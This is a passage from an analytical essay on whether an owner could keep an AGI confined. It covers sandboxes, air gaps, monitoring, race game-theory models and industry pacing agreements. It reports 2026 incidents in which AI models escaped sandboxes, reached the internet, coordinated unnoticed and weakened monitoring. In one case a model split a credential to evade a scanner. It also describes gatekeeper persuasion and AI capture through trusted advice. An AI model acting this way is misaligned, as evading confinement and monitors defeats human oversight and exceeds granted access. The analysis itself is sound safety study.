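The threat isn't always believable either. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that harmed the attacker more than coming second in AI would. Hacking is less risky, but it is a poor deterrent if the victim blames a bug for its failed training run. The prospect of attack also gives owners a reason to hide their projects and move them underground, which makes it harder for rivals to judge how close those projects are to AGI and more tempting to strike early.

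These objections count heavily against MAIM as a stable peace, but states would still have a motive for sabotage. They are unlikely to launch a missile strike over a company's modest lead in coding tools, but they might launch one against an owner whose lead could let it dominate them. The largest leads considered in the argument for confinement are therefore also the hardest to protect.

### Does better security encourage racing?

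Better security might also worsen the race to build AGI. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two hypothetical worlds. In the first, anyone can steal any model, so nobody gains an advantage by paying to train one, and only a philanthropist would build an AGI. In the second, theft is impossible and whoever builds an AGI first can dominate everyone else, so companies and states have an enormous incentive to invest and to hurry. Each improvement in security moves the real world closer to the second.

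The post also raises a problem for its own argument that weak security discourages investment. States could almost certainly have stolen an AGI in 2025, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Investors may have ignored the risk of theft or expected to profit anyway. A thief still needs many chips to run a stolen model, can't easily sell it openly to the owner's customers, and may find it out of date within months. Preventing theft may therefore protect only part of the owner's reward.

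Theft can also speed up a race. In Dean's scenario, China steals the best American model in early 2027, which narrows the gap and intensifies the competition. A leader with a rival close behind has less time for safety work, as Bostrom warned. Weak security also lets criminals and terrorists get dangerous models, and the post accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

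Security probably encourages racing less than the two extreme worlds suggest, because companies were already racing when theft was fairly easy. Its effect on an owner with a large lead is more direct. If rivals can't steal the AGI, they have to build their own or stop the owner from using it, so an owner who keeps thieves out may need to spend more on air defences and a second site.

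## Containment of the system itself

An owner who keeps out every thief and saboteur still has to stop the AGI itself from getting out. This half of the fourth premise is harder to judge because the owner keeps making the system more capable, so a box that holds this year's version may fail to hold a later one.

### How isolation, air gaps and limits on communication work

Developers usually isolate an AI system by running it in a sandbox, a software environment separated from the rest of the computer and from the company's network. The system can write and run programs there, but it shouldn't be able to open other files or contact other machines. Sandboxes are cheap, and a developer can run thousands on ordinary servers. They work only if the staff have set them up correctly and the software has no flaw the system can find.

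An air gap prevents a software flaw from giving the system a route to the internet. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, security specialists told Alspach (2026) that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking skills (*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). But people use the term "air gap" loosely. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* defines it as physical or logical isolation, and logical isolation still depends on software that somebody has to configure. Even with a physical gap, staff have to carry data in and results out.

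RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special sites for running trained models, with strict internal partitions and "data diodes", which let data pass in only one direction. RAND thinks owners can build these sites today with proven technology. The design is meant to protect models from foreign states, but a diode that only lets data in would also block outgoing messages from the model itself. An owner could use one to supply a boxed AGI with new scientific papers and market prices, but would need another channel to get its answers out.

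The owner can control escape through communication by limiting who can talk to the system, how much it can send and in what form. A yes-or-no answer lets the system choose between two messages, and 20 such answers let it choose between about a million. A ten-page report lets it choose between vastly more. The owner also has to limit what copies of the system can send to each other. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's agents had cooperated for months before the July break-in without the staff noticing. OpenAI now restricts communication to agents with authorisation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

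### Why every useful output carries some influence

An AGI in a completely sealed box is useless, so its owner has to let some output through. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that the AI can talk to one person, Alice, and that its owner hopes to get new technology through her. If no human could have invented this technology, Alice will have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act on the outside world through her, even if it never tries to talk her into releasing it.

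The owner wants to act on the system's designs and plans, so whatever the system puts into them affects the world outside the box. Staff can test whether a new chip runs fast, but they may not be able to tell whether it also does something else.

The supplement concludes that an owner who lets the system affect the world loses the safety of the box. That seems too strong for some kinds of work. If the system proves a theorem and Lean accepts the proof, the owner can let out only the fact that the theorem is true. The danger depends on how much of the output people act on without being able to check it. The supplement is also about superintelligence, whose inventions it compares to machines built by aliens. An AGI about as able as the owner's best engineers would produce work that those engineers could review, though slowly. But the outputs that are easiest to check, such as proofs, aren't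 usually the most profitable.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI tightened its containment after the July break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. The company also redesigned its networks so that breaking through one barrier would not by itself give a model access to the internet.

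OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine what the model has done. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that the monitors raised the alarm within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. Yet the model kept working for nearly two and a half hours before staff stopped it, although the August rule required them to pause it within about 42 minutes. In two and a half hours, an AGI that worked a hundred times as fast as a person would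 do what takes a person 250 hours, or about six working weeks.

Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped its frontier training again, this time for 11 days. On 23 October, it announced that it would train its most advanced models with no internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) quotes the announcement, which describes an "offline world" of saved web pages where models can still learn to browse and use applications. OpenAI had built this world before September, and the model had escaped from it.

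During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack the new defences. According to Business Standard, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the services that still had some outside connection, which OpenAI had kept for measurement, logging and authentication. But they found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors.

Anthropic's hacking tests had started with weaker defences. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic added a program that recognises and blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. The program doesn't wait for a human decision, so it avoids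 the delay that OpenAI had in September.

A wider search then found that Claude models had also taken unauthorised actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations on 9 October. When Anthropic tested its new tools, they blocked all the known cases, but this offers limited reassurance because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

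| When in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
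| 20 September | OpenAI | Frontier training | 11 days |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Until it has shown that its safeguards are reliable |
| 23 October (announced) | OpenAI | Live internet access in frontier training | Until better safeguards justify more access |

### Engineering mistakes and the system's own motives

In October, 463 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter asking developers to air-gap models with hacking abilities by default until an international body has set standards for safer ways to connect them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun didn't sign. According to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), he described the incidents as engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat.

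Anthropic's July incidents fit his description well. Somebody had left internet access open by mistake, and the instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no connection. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find out how far the problem went, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. OpenAI's July incident fits less well, because the models broke out of a sandbox that OpenAI had sealed.

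Careful staff can make configuration mistakes rarer, and the improvement lasts. But if the system can find flaws that nobody knew about, the owner has to keep paying for stronger defences as the system improves.

An owner can also try to give the system less reason to leave. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala suggests combining outside safeguards with some internal motivation to stay contained. Anthropic tested something close to the opposite by training one of its Opus-class models in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems to complete its task. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

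Another AI simulated the outside world in these tests, so the results may not predict what the model would do with real computers. But they suggest that better training can make an AI easier to confine. Such training is hard to do well. When Anthropic checked its own training environments in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included cheating and broken tasks.

### What containment costs

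OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, 100 out of every 120 would be left for the work itself, so output would fall by about 17%. In the worked example, this would cut the owner's monthly gain from 3 to 2.5, a reduction of 6 over a year. Since the owner loses 200 if it loses control, monitoring is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that by more than three percentage points. This calculation overstates the case against confinement, because OpenAI monitors only part of its work and an owner that released its system would need monitoring too.

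The delays may be a greater burden. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about an eighth of the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measured between Chinese models and the leaders. The lead probably shrank by less than 25 days, since other research continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company also delayed parts of the development and release of its model Astra. Experts cited by Forlini estimate that investigating the July break-in used another $4 million to $15 million of computing. From April, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Much of that effort went into keeping outsiders out, so only part of it counts as containment.

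None of this created a true air gap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them. He also doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did it alone, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports. A security engineer at OpenAI made the related point that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. In his conference talk *So you think you can airgap?* (2026), Ziyad Edher, who works on infrastructure and security at Anthropic, also treated a true air gap as impractical for remote research.

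OpenAI compromised by restricting its models to an offline environment while still letting researchers run experiments remotely. This keeps most of the staff's convenience but leaves some connections that a model might exploit. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI has said complete isolation isn't feasible for now, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

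An owner that wants to be the only one with an AGI has a stronger reason than the companies Adler had in mind to accept the drawbacks he describes. It has no customers to serve from the same machines, and it may already need a small, closely supervised staff to reach RAND's highest security level. But working on site could slow its research as much as strict secrecy would.

### The prediction that nobody would use a box

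The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI companies won't keep their systems confined. It says companies connect their systems to everything they can because connected systems make more money, and that a company that held back would lose to a more reckless one.

Events in 2026 have made the supplement partly out of date. Two leading companies cut off internet access, even though this meant delaying their work and accepting large costs. The supplement also overestimated AI companies' caution by assuming that they didn't give models internet access during training. OpenAI's October announcement shows that some frontier models had it.

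But the prediction still describes the products these companies sell, which browse the web and read people's email. The restrictions are also temporary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company has stopped developing more capable models. They have boxed their models for training and testing but still intend to release them.

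### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, once played a boxed AI in a private chat and won $20 by persuading the gatekeeper to let him out. He would have paid nothing if he had failed. According to his account in the supplement, he didn't cheat by offering the gatekeeper $21 to concede.

Yudkowsky's AI-box game is good evidence that a gatekeeper may not keep saying no. Using only text, Yudkowsky got another person to give in, and an AGI might argue better than he did.

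The experiment provides little evidence of how often an AI could persuade a guard to release it, because one win doesn't give a success rate. The chat was also private, so outsiders can't judge the winning argument. The gatekeeper risked $20 and knew that no AI would escape. A real guard could lose a job or go to prison, and would have colleagues to consult. But a real AGI could offer real rewards, such as a cure for the guard's sick child, and could keep trying for months.

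How the owner divides authority among the guards probably matters more than how stubborn each guard is. Suppose each guard independently has a 10% chance of giving in during a year. If 20 guards can each release the system alone, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. If release requires two particular guards to agree, the chance is 1%. The same argument might well persuade both, though, which would make the second figure higher.

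The models that got out in 2026 didn't need to persuade a guard. Persuasion may matter more for later systems, once software defences are stronger and people are the easiest way out. One researcher at a leading company expects models smarter than people to "trick us successfully", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

### Control through trusted advice

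Sotala describes a case in which the box never fails. The AI gives advice, the advice turns out well, and people gradually stop checking it. After a few years, anyone who wants to reject a recommendation has to explain why they know better, so in practice the AI makes the decisions even though it can't act on them.

Even sensible people could end up deferring to the AI. Sotala cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that officials often follow procedures to the letter because nobody can then blame them for the result. Following a trusted AI would protect them from blame even better. They may also lack the time to do anything else. An official with 200 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Sotala also cites missile-defence systems, some of which give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

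Following the system's advice without checking it saves the owner time and money if the advice serves the owner's interests. If the system has other aims, the owner could spend years carrying out its plans while believing that the confinement had worked. Stronger confinement doesn't prevent this, because the owner allows the advice out of the box.

The owner can guard against this by giving some decisions to people who haven't seen the AI's advice, and by adding deliberate errors to the recommendations to see whether anyone notices. Both measures take staff time, so they reduce the AI's usefulness, which the third premise relies on. An owner in a close race will be tempted to drop them, especially after the advice has been right for a year.

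An owner who uses AI systems to guard a boxed AGI has to trust the guards as well as the AGI. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and its agents have already searched the company's defences for weaknesses. If an agent found a weakness and did not report it, the staff might never know. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary programming work. According to Clubic, OpenAI says the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do so.

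### How long the box has to hold

The argument for confinement requires the box to hold only as long as the lead lasts. In the worked example, the lead lasts 12 months, and the chance of losing control in that time is 2%.

OpenAI had models escape at least twice between July and September, and kept control of them both times. Even with only two escapes a year, about 99 out of 100 would have to end with the system back under control to keep the risk at that 2%. That is believable for models that leave a sandbox to finish a task and make little effort to stay out, but very optimistic for an AGI that had planned its escape.

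OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get past its defences, but accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. If a system is near human level and staff can check its output, its owner can probably contain it for several months, and a large lead would justify the sacrifices this requires. If the system mostly does routine work, containing it for several months at a time may be enough, because the owner can repair the box faster than the system outgrows it.

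The most profitable use of a boxed AGI is to build a better one, but this also shortens the time the box will hold. After six months of AI research, the owner may have to contain a system far more capable than the one it designed the box for. It could leave the new system switched off until the defences are ready, as OpenAI did with its largest run, but each month of waiting shrinks its lead. No developer has yet shown that it can contain a system far more capable than the people guarding it, however much it spends.

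## Why an owner might release the system anyway

An owner may release the system even if the box works. The fifth premise of the argument for confinement is that the owner can hold back because its rivals are far behind and its finances are strong. This premise fails if the owner runs out of money or a rival gets close, and it matters little if the owner wants something other than to stay ahead of its rivals.

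In 2016, Sotala gave four reasons why someone might deliberately free an AI: profit or competitive pressure, ethical objections to confinement, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) adds criminal and terrorist aims. Sotala doesn't distinguish releasing an AI to users from releasing it to act on its own, but in most of his examples it acts on its own, for instance by running a company. The table below is a judgement about which owners each reason would sway.

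| Reason | Owners it could sway | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|
| Profit or competition | Companies that live on sales, start-ups, armies facing a faster enemy | To users if the owner sells access, to act if the system runs a business or a weapon |
| Crime or terrorism | Gangs and extremist groups | Mostly to act |
| Ethical objections | A founder or designer who answers to nobody | To act |
| Confidence in its safety | Any owner whose tests have gone well | Either |
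| Desperation | A dying person, a state losing a war, a failing company | Mostly to act, though a failing company may need customers more |

### Crime, conscience and desperation

A criminal gang is unlikely to build an AGI, since the leading developers now spend over $17 billion a quarter, but it might steal one or download published weights. The gang would probably let the system out to commit fraud but keep it from other gangs, which would compete for the same victims. Terrorists who only wanted to do damage would have no lead over competitors to protect and might give copies to anyone.

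The ethical reason for release is that machines may have moral rights. Sotala suggests that a designer could come to see an AI as something like a child that deserves to act for itself, even if the designer knew it couldn't suffer. Selling access wouldn't satisfy this designer, because the system would just be working for more people. Another moral objection to confinement is that it keeps cures and cheap expertise from people who need them. The owner could answer that objection without setting the system free, by sharing its results or letting people use it. An owner with directors, shareholders and a security team would find it hard to act on either objection, so these objections matter most when one person controls the system.

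Someone close to death might free a dangerous AGI because even a small chance of a cure is better than none. Sotala credits the argument to Miller, who also applied it to the losing side in a war. The choice is rational for anyone who mainly values their own survival. In the worked example, an owner who loses control of the system loses 200. For an owner with only 20 left to lose, keeping the system confined is worth 29.6 and releasing it is worth 35, so this owner should release it even though confinement is safer. A company about to go bankrupt is in a similar position.

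### How long a developer could go without sales

Profit gives nearly every company a reason to release the system. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable because Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

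OpenAI and Anthropic have both been raising money. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports that OpenAI had raised $11 billion of a round that could reach $20 billion. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported that it might raise up to $100 billion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs per quarter | $20.9 billion | $17.5 billion |
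| New money, at most | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| How long that would cover all costs with no sales | About 12 weeks | About 17 months |

Anthropic could last longer than this because it already had large reserves. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* found that in June the company held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. The $80.7 billion net loss in its share prospectus makes its position look worse than it is, because $72.4 billion of that loss reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares. The notes rose mainly because the company had become more valuable.

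A company without customers would also need fewer chips, which should lower its costs. But Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing from Amazon, Google and others, and it would still owe much of that money if it had no customers. It would have to find its own uses for the chips.

Few owners would stop all sales, since they could withhold the AGI and keep selling older models. Suppose customers then left for rivals and revenue fell by 20% a quarter while costs stayed the same. Over a year, Anthropic would need about $30 billion to cover the shortfall, which it could probably pay from its reserves and its share sale. OpenAI would need about $60 billion, compared with about $44 billion if its losses continued at their present rate. Withholding the AGI would therefore add about $16 billion to what OpenAI already needs from investors.

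Those investors may be the tighter constraint. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares went on sale at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Buyers were paying for growth, which had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes how OpenAI set off talk of a bubble when it reported annualised revenue $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. Investors might accept a year without new products if they believed the AGI was earning more in-house, but the owner would have to convince them without revealing too much about what the system could do.

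A company can also make money by letting the AGI act for it. Sotala expects start-ups to put an AI in charge of a business sooner than established companies do, because they have less to lose if it malfunctions. The danger of large losses doesn't always deter people. Firms still trust automated traders with enormous sums, even after Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012.

Armies have a similar incentive to let machines act. Sotala cites work on the American military's plan to move people from "in the loop", where they approve each use of force, to "on the loop", where they supervise and step in if something goes wrong. A state can fund a boxed AGI from taxes indefinitely, but it may still give up human approval if an enemy's weapons react in seconds.

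### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the care that teams take when they race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

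A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends only on enmity and on Δ, its advantage in capability over the second team:

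leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose that Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team can win only by going below 0.2, which gives it at most a 20% chance of a working AI and an expected payoff of at most 0.2. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI has a 40% chance of working but is worth half as much to the second team, so the expected payoff is again 0.2. The second team therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by undercutting it.

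Some made-up figures illustrate how long a lead an owner needs to take precautions such as confinement. Suppose full precautions, including a strict box, would delay the owner by six months compared with taking none. If developers consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the owner needs a six-month lead to take every precaution. With a three-month lead it takes half of them, and with a one-month lead it takes a sixth. If developers minded a rival's success only half as much, a three-month lead would be enough for the owner to take every precaution.

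The formulas also give the overall chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

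These races are more dangerous with more rivals and more enmity. A higher µ makes them safer, because teams then differ more in capability and can gain less by skimping on precautions. The two zeros are for teams that know nothing about where they stand. Cutting precautions improves their chance of winning too little to justify the added risk.

More knowledge often increases the danger in this model, and confining the system keeps rivals ignorant. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later study of the same kind of race, finds that knowledge can raise or lower the danger. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but take fewer safety precautions when they learn that they are close. An owner with a very large lead may therefore do better to reveal it, which is possible without releasing the system, by publishing a proof the system found.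 An owner with a small lead has more reason to keep it secret.

The exact percentages depend on assumptions that no real race meets: every team chooses once, the winner takes everything, and a disaster is equally bad for all. The link between a team's lead and its caution is more believable, because it requires only a rival that could win by being less careful.

### How a large prize makes waiting harder

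*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), starts with two countries that are equally far along. Each chooses whether to develop AGI carefully or to go faster and give less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one of them hurries, the careful one finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either hurries, both lose c because of the added danger.

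A country that hurries while the other is careful raises its expected prize by

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.2 for x, the gain is 24. If the danger means a loss of 10, each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, each ends up with 50, although each would have had 60 if both had been careful.

If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 30, a country that hurries alone gets 54, less than the 60 it gets when both are careful, so two careful countries have no reason to change. But their agreement is fragile, because if one country hurries anyway, the other gets 30 by hurrying too and only 6 by staying careful. The danger is already there, so staying careful lowers the second country's chance of winning without making anyone safer.

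*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that, in its model, the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting so much that competitors deploy their systems early, however large the shared catastrophe. Theories of investment, by contrast, usually favor waiting when a mistake would do great harm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is worthwhile. It argues that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate the prize, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. This last effect also appears in all of Abraham and colleagues' games, where a country wants to hurry if it believes its rival will.

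They also consider a race with many rounds, in which nobody builds AGI in a given round with probability p, and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If each country sticks to one strategy throughout, careful development by both is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

Here C is what a country earns in a round if both are careful, and F is what it earns if it alone hurries. With a gain of 24 and a danger of 10, the left side is about 1.6 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 14 if the chance is 50%. Caution therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets nearer. A company that hurries probably has better products to sell along the way, which makes F larger than C, and in this example neither side then stays careful. The threat of permanent retaliation can help if each country can see what the other is doing.

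The argument for confinement depends on the lead being worth a great deal, but rivals who believe that it is will race harder and shorten it. At the White House in September 2026, President Trump said that there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In RAND's model, someone who agrees with him would set B close to zero. This raises the gain from hurrying from 24 to 30, so it takes a greater danger to make anyone wait.

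Neither model includes a separate decision about release, but Armstrong and colleagues' result supports Bostrom's point that only a long lead gives an owner time to delay. In the worked example, release was already the better choice when the closest rival was three months behind. An owner that can't see its rivals' confined systems may also have to act as if its lead were short, even when it's long.

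### Confidence and learning from use

An owner may release a system because it believes the system is safe. Sotala separates confidence that an AI is too weak to do harm from confidence that it has good values. An AGI isn't weak, so its owner needs good evidence about its values. Developers often argue that they can get this evidence only by putting a system to use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the most detailed example. The company let some of its staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one kept looking for a way through.

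In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark told participants to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then posted on GitHub. In another case, it tried to access other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner spotted a login credential and blocked it, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

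OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, including a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since.

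This is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss, but weak evidence for releasing the system, because OpenAI learned all of this from its own staff. The model did need enough freedom to write code and use tools, so to find such failures, the owner of a boxed AGI would have to let it take some actions inside the company but wouldn't need customers.

OpenAI also lost part of a lead through the episode. The model's post on GitHub contained a new method for training small language models efficiently. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and at least six later record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the benchmark, also adopted the method and credited the post.

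Public use would reveal rare failures faster. Suppose staff run 2,000 sessions a day. They would see a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions about every five days, but one that happens once in ten million only about every 14 years. A public service with ten million sessions a day would produce the rarer failure about once a day. Its users would suffer the consequences, though, and with an AGI the first such failure might be one that the owner can't undo. Learning about failures from public use makes most sense when each failure is small and reversible.

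Confidence also becomes more dangerous as the number of owners grows. If five owners each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that their system is safe to release, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Sotala similarly argues that one group's careful confinement achieves little if another group later frees its own AI.

### Whether owners can hold back together

Owners who would all prefer to wait could agree to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown that a large group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Amodei feared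 that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

In Amodei's plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter most for the problem in RAND's model, because a company that can check what its rivals are doing has less reason to assume they are hurrying. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

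Amodei's plan would slow development rather than confine finished systems, so companies would go on training and selling models. But if the leading developers all slowed down together, an owner with a short lead could take precautions that would put its lead at risk if it slowed down alone.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also proposed common limits in a company post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

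Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Parts of the plan give China some grounds for this view. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop its companies from distilling American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

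On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. None of these promises limits how fast a company develops a system or when it may release one.

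American competition law makes a stronger agreement difficult. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection. Amodei asked the government for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that the idea has met resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies, who worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

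Within about a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of having agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need a waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company wouldn't wait for one. Public statements of support don't prove an agreement, but the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage even informal talks.

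Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make the race more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would burden newcomers far more than rich, established companies. A general slowdown would favor whichever company was ahead when it began, so a company in second place has less reason to agree to one, even if the safety argument is right.

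A single owner can hold back without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Together with OpenAI's training pauses, this shows that developers with close rivals will accept delays of several weeks, but the worked example requires a delay of twelve months.

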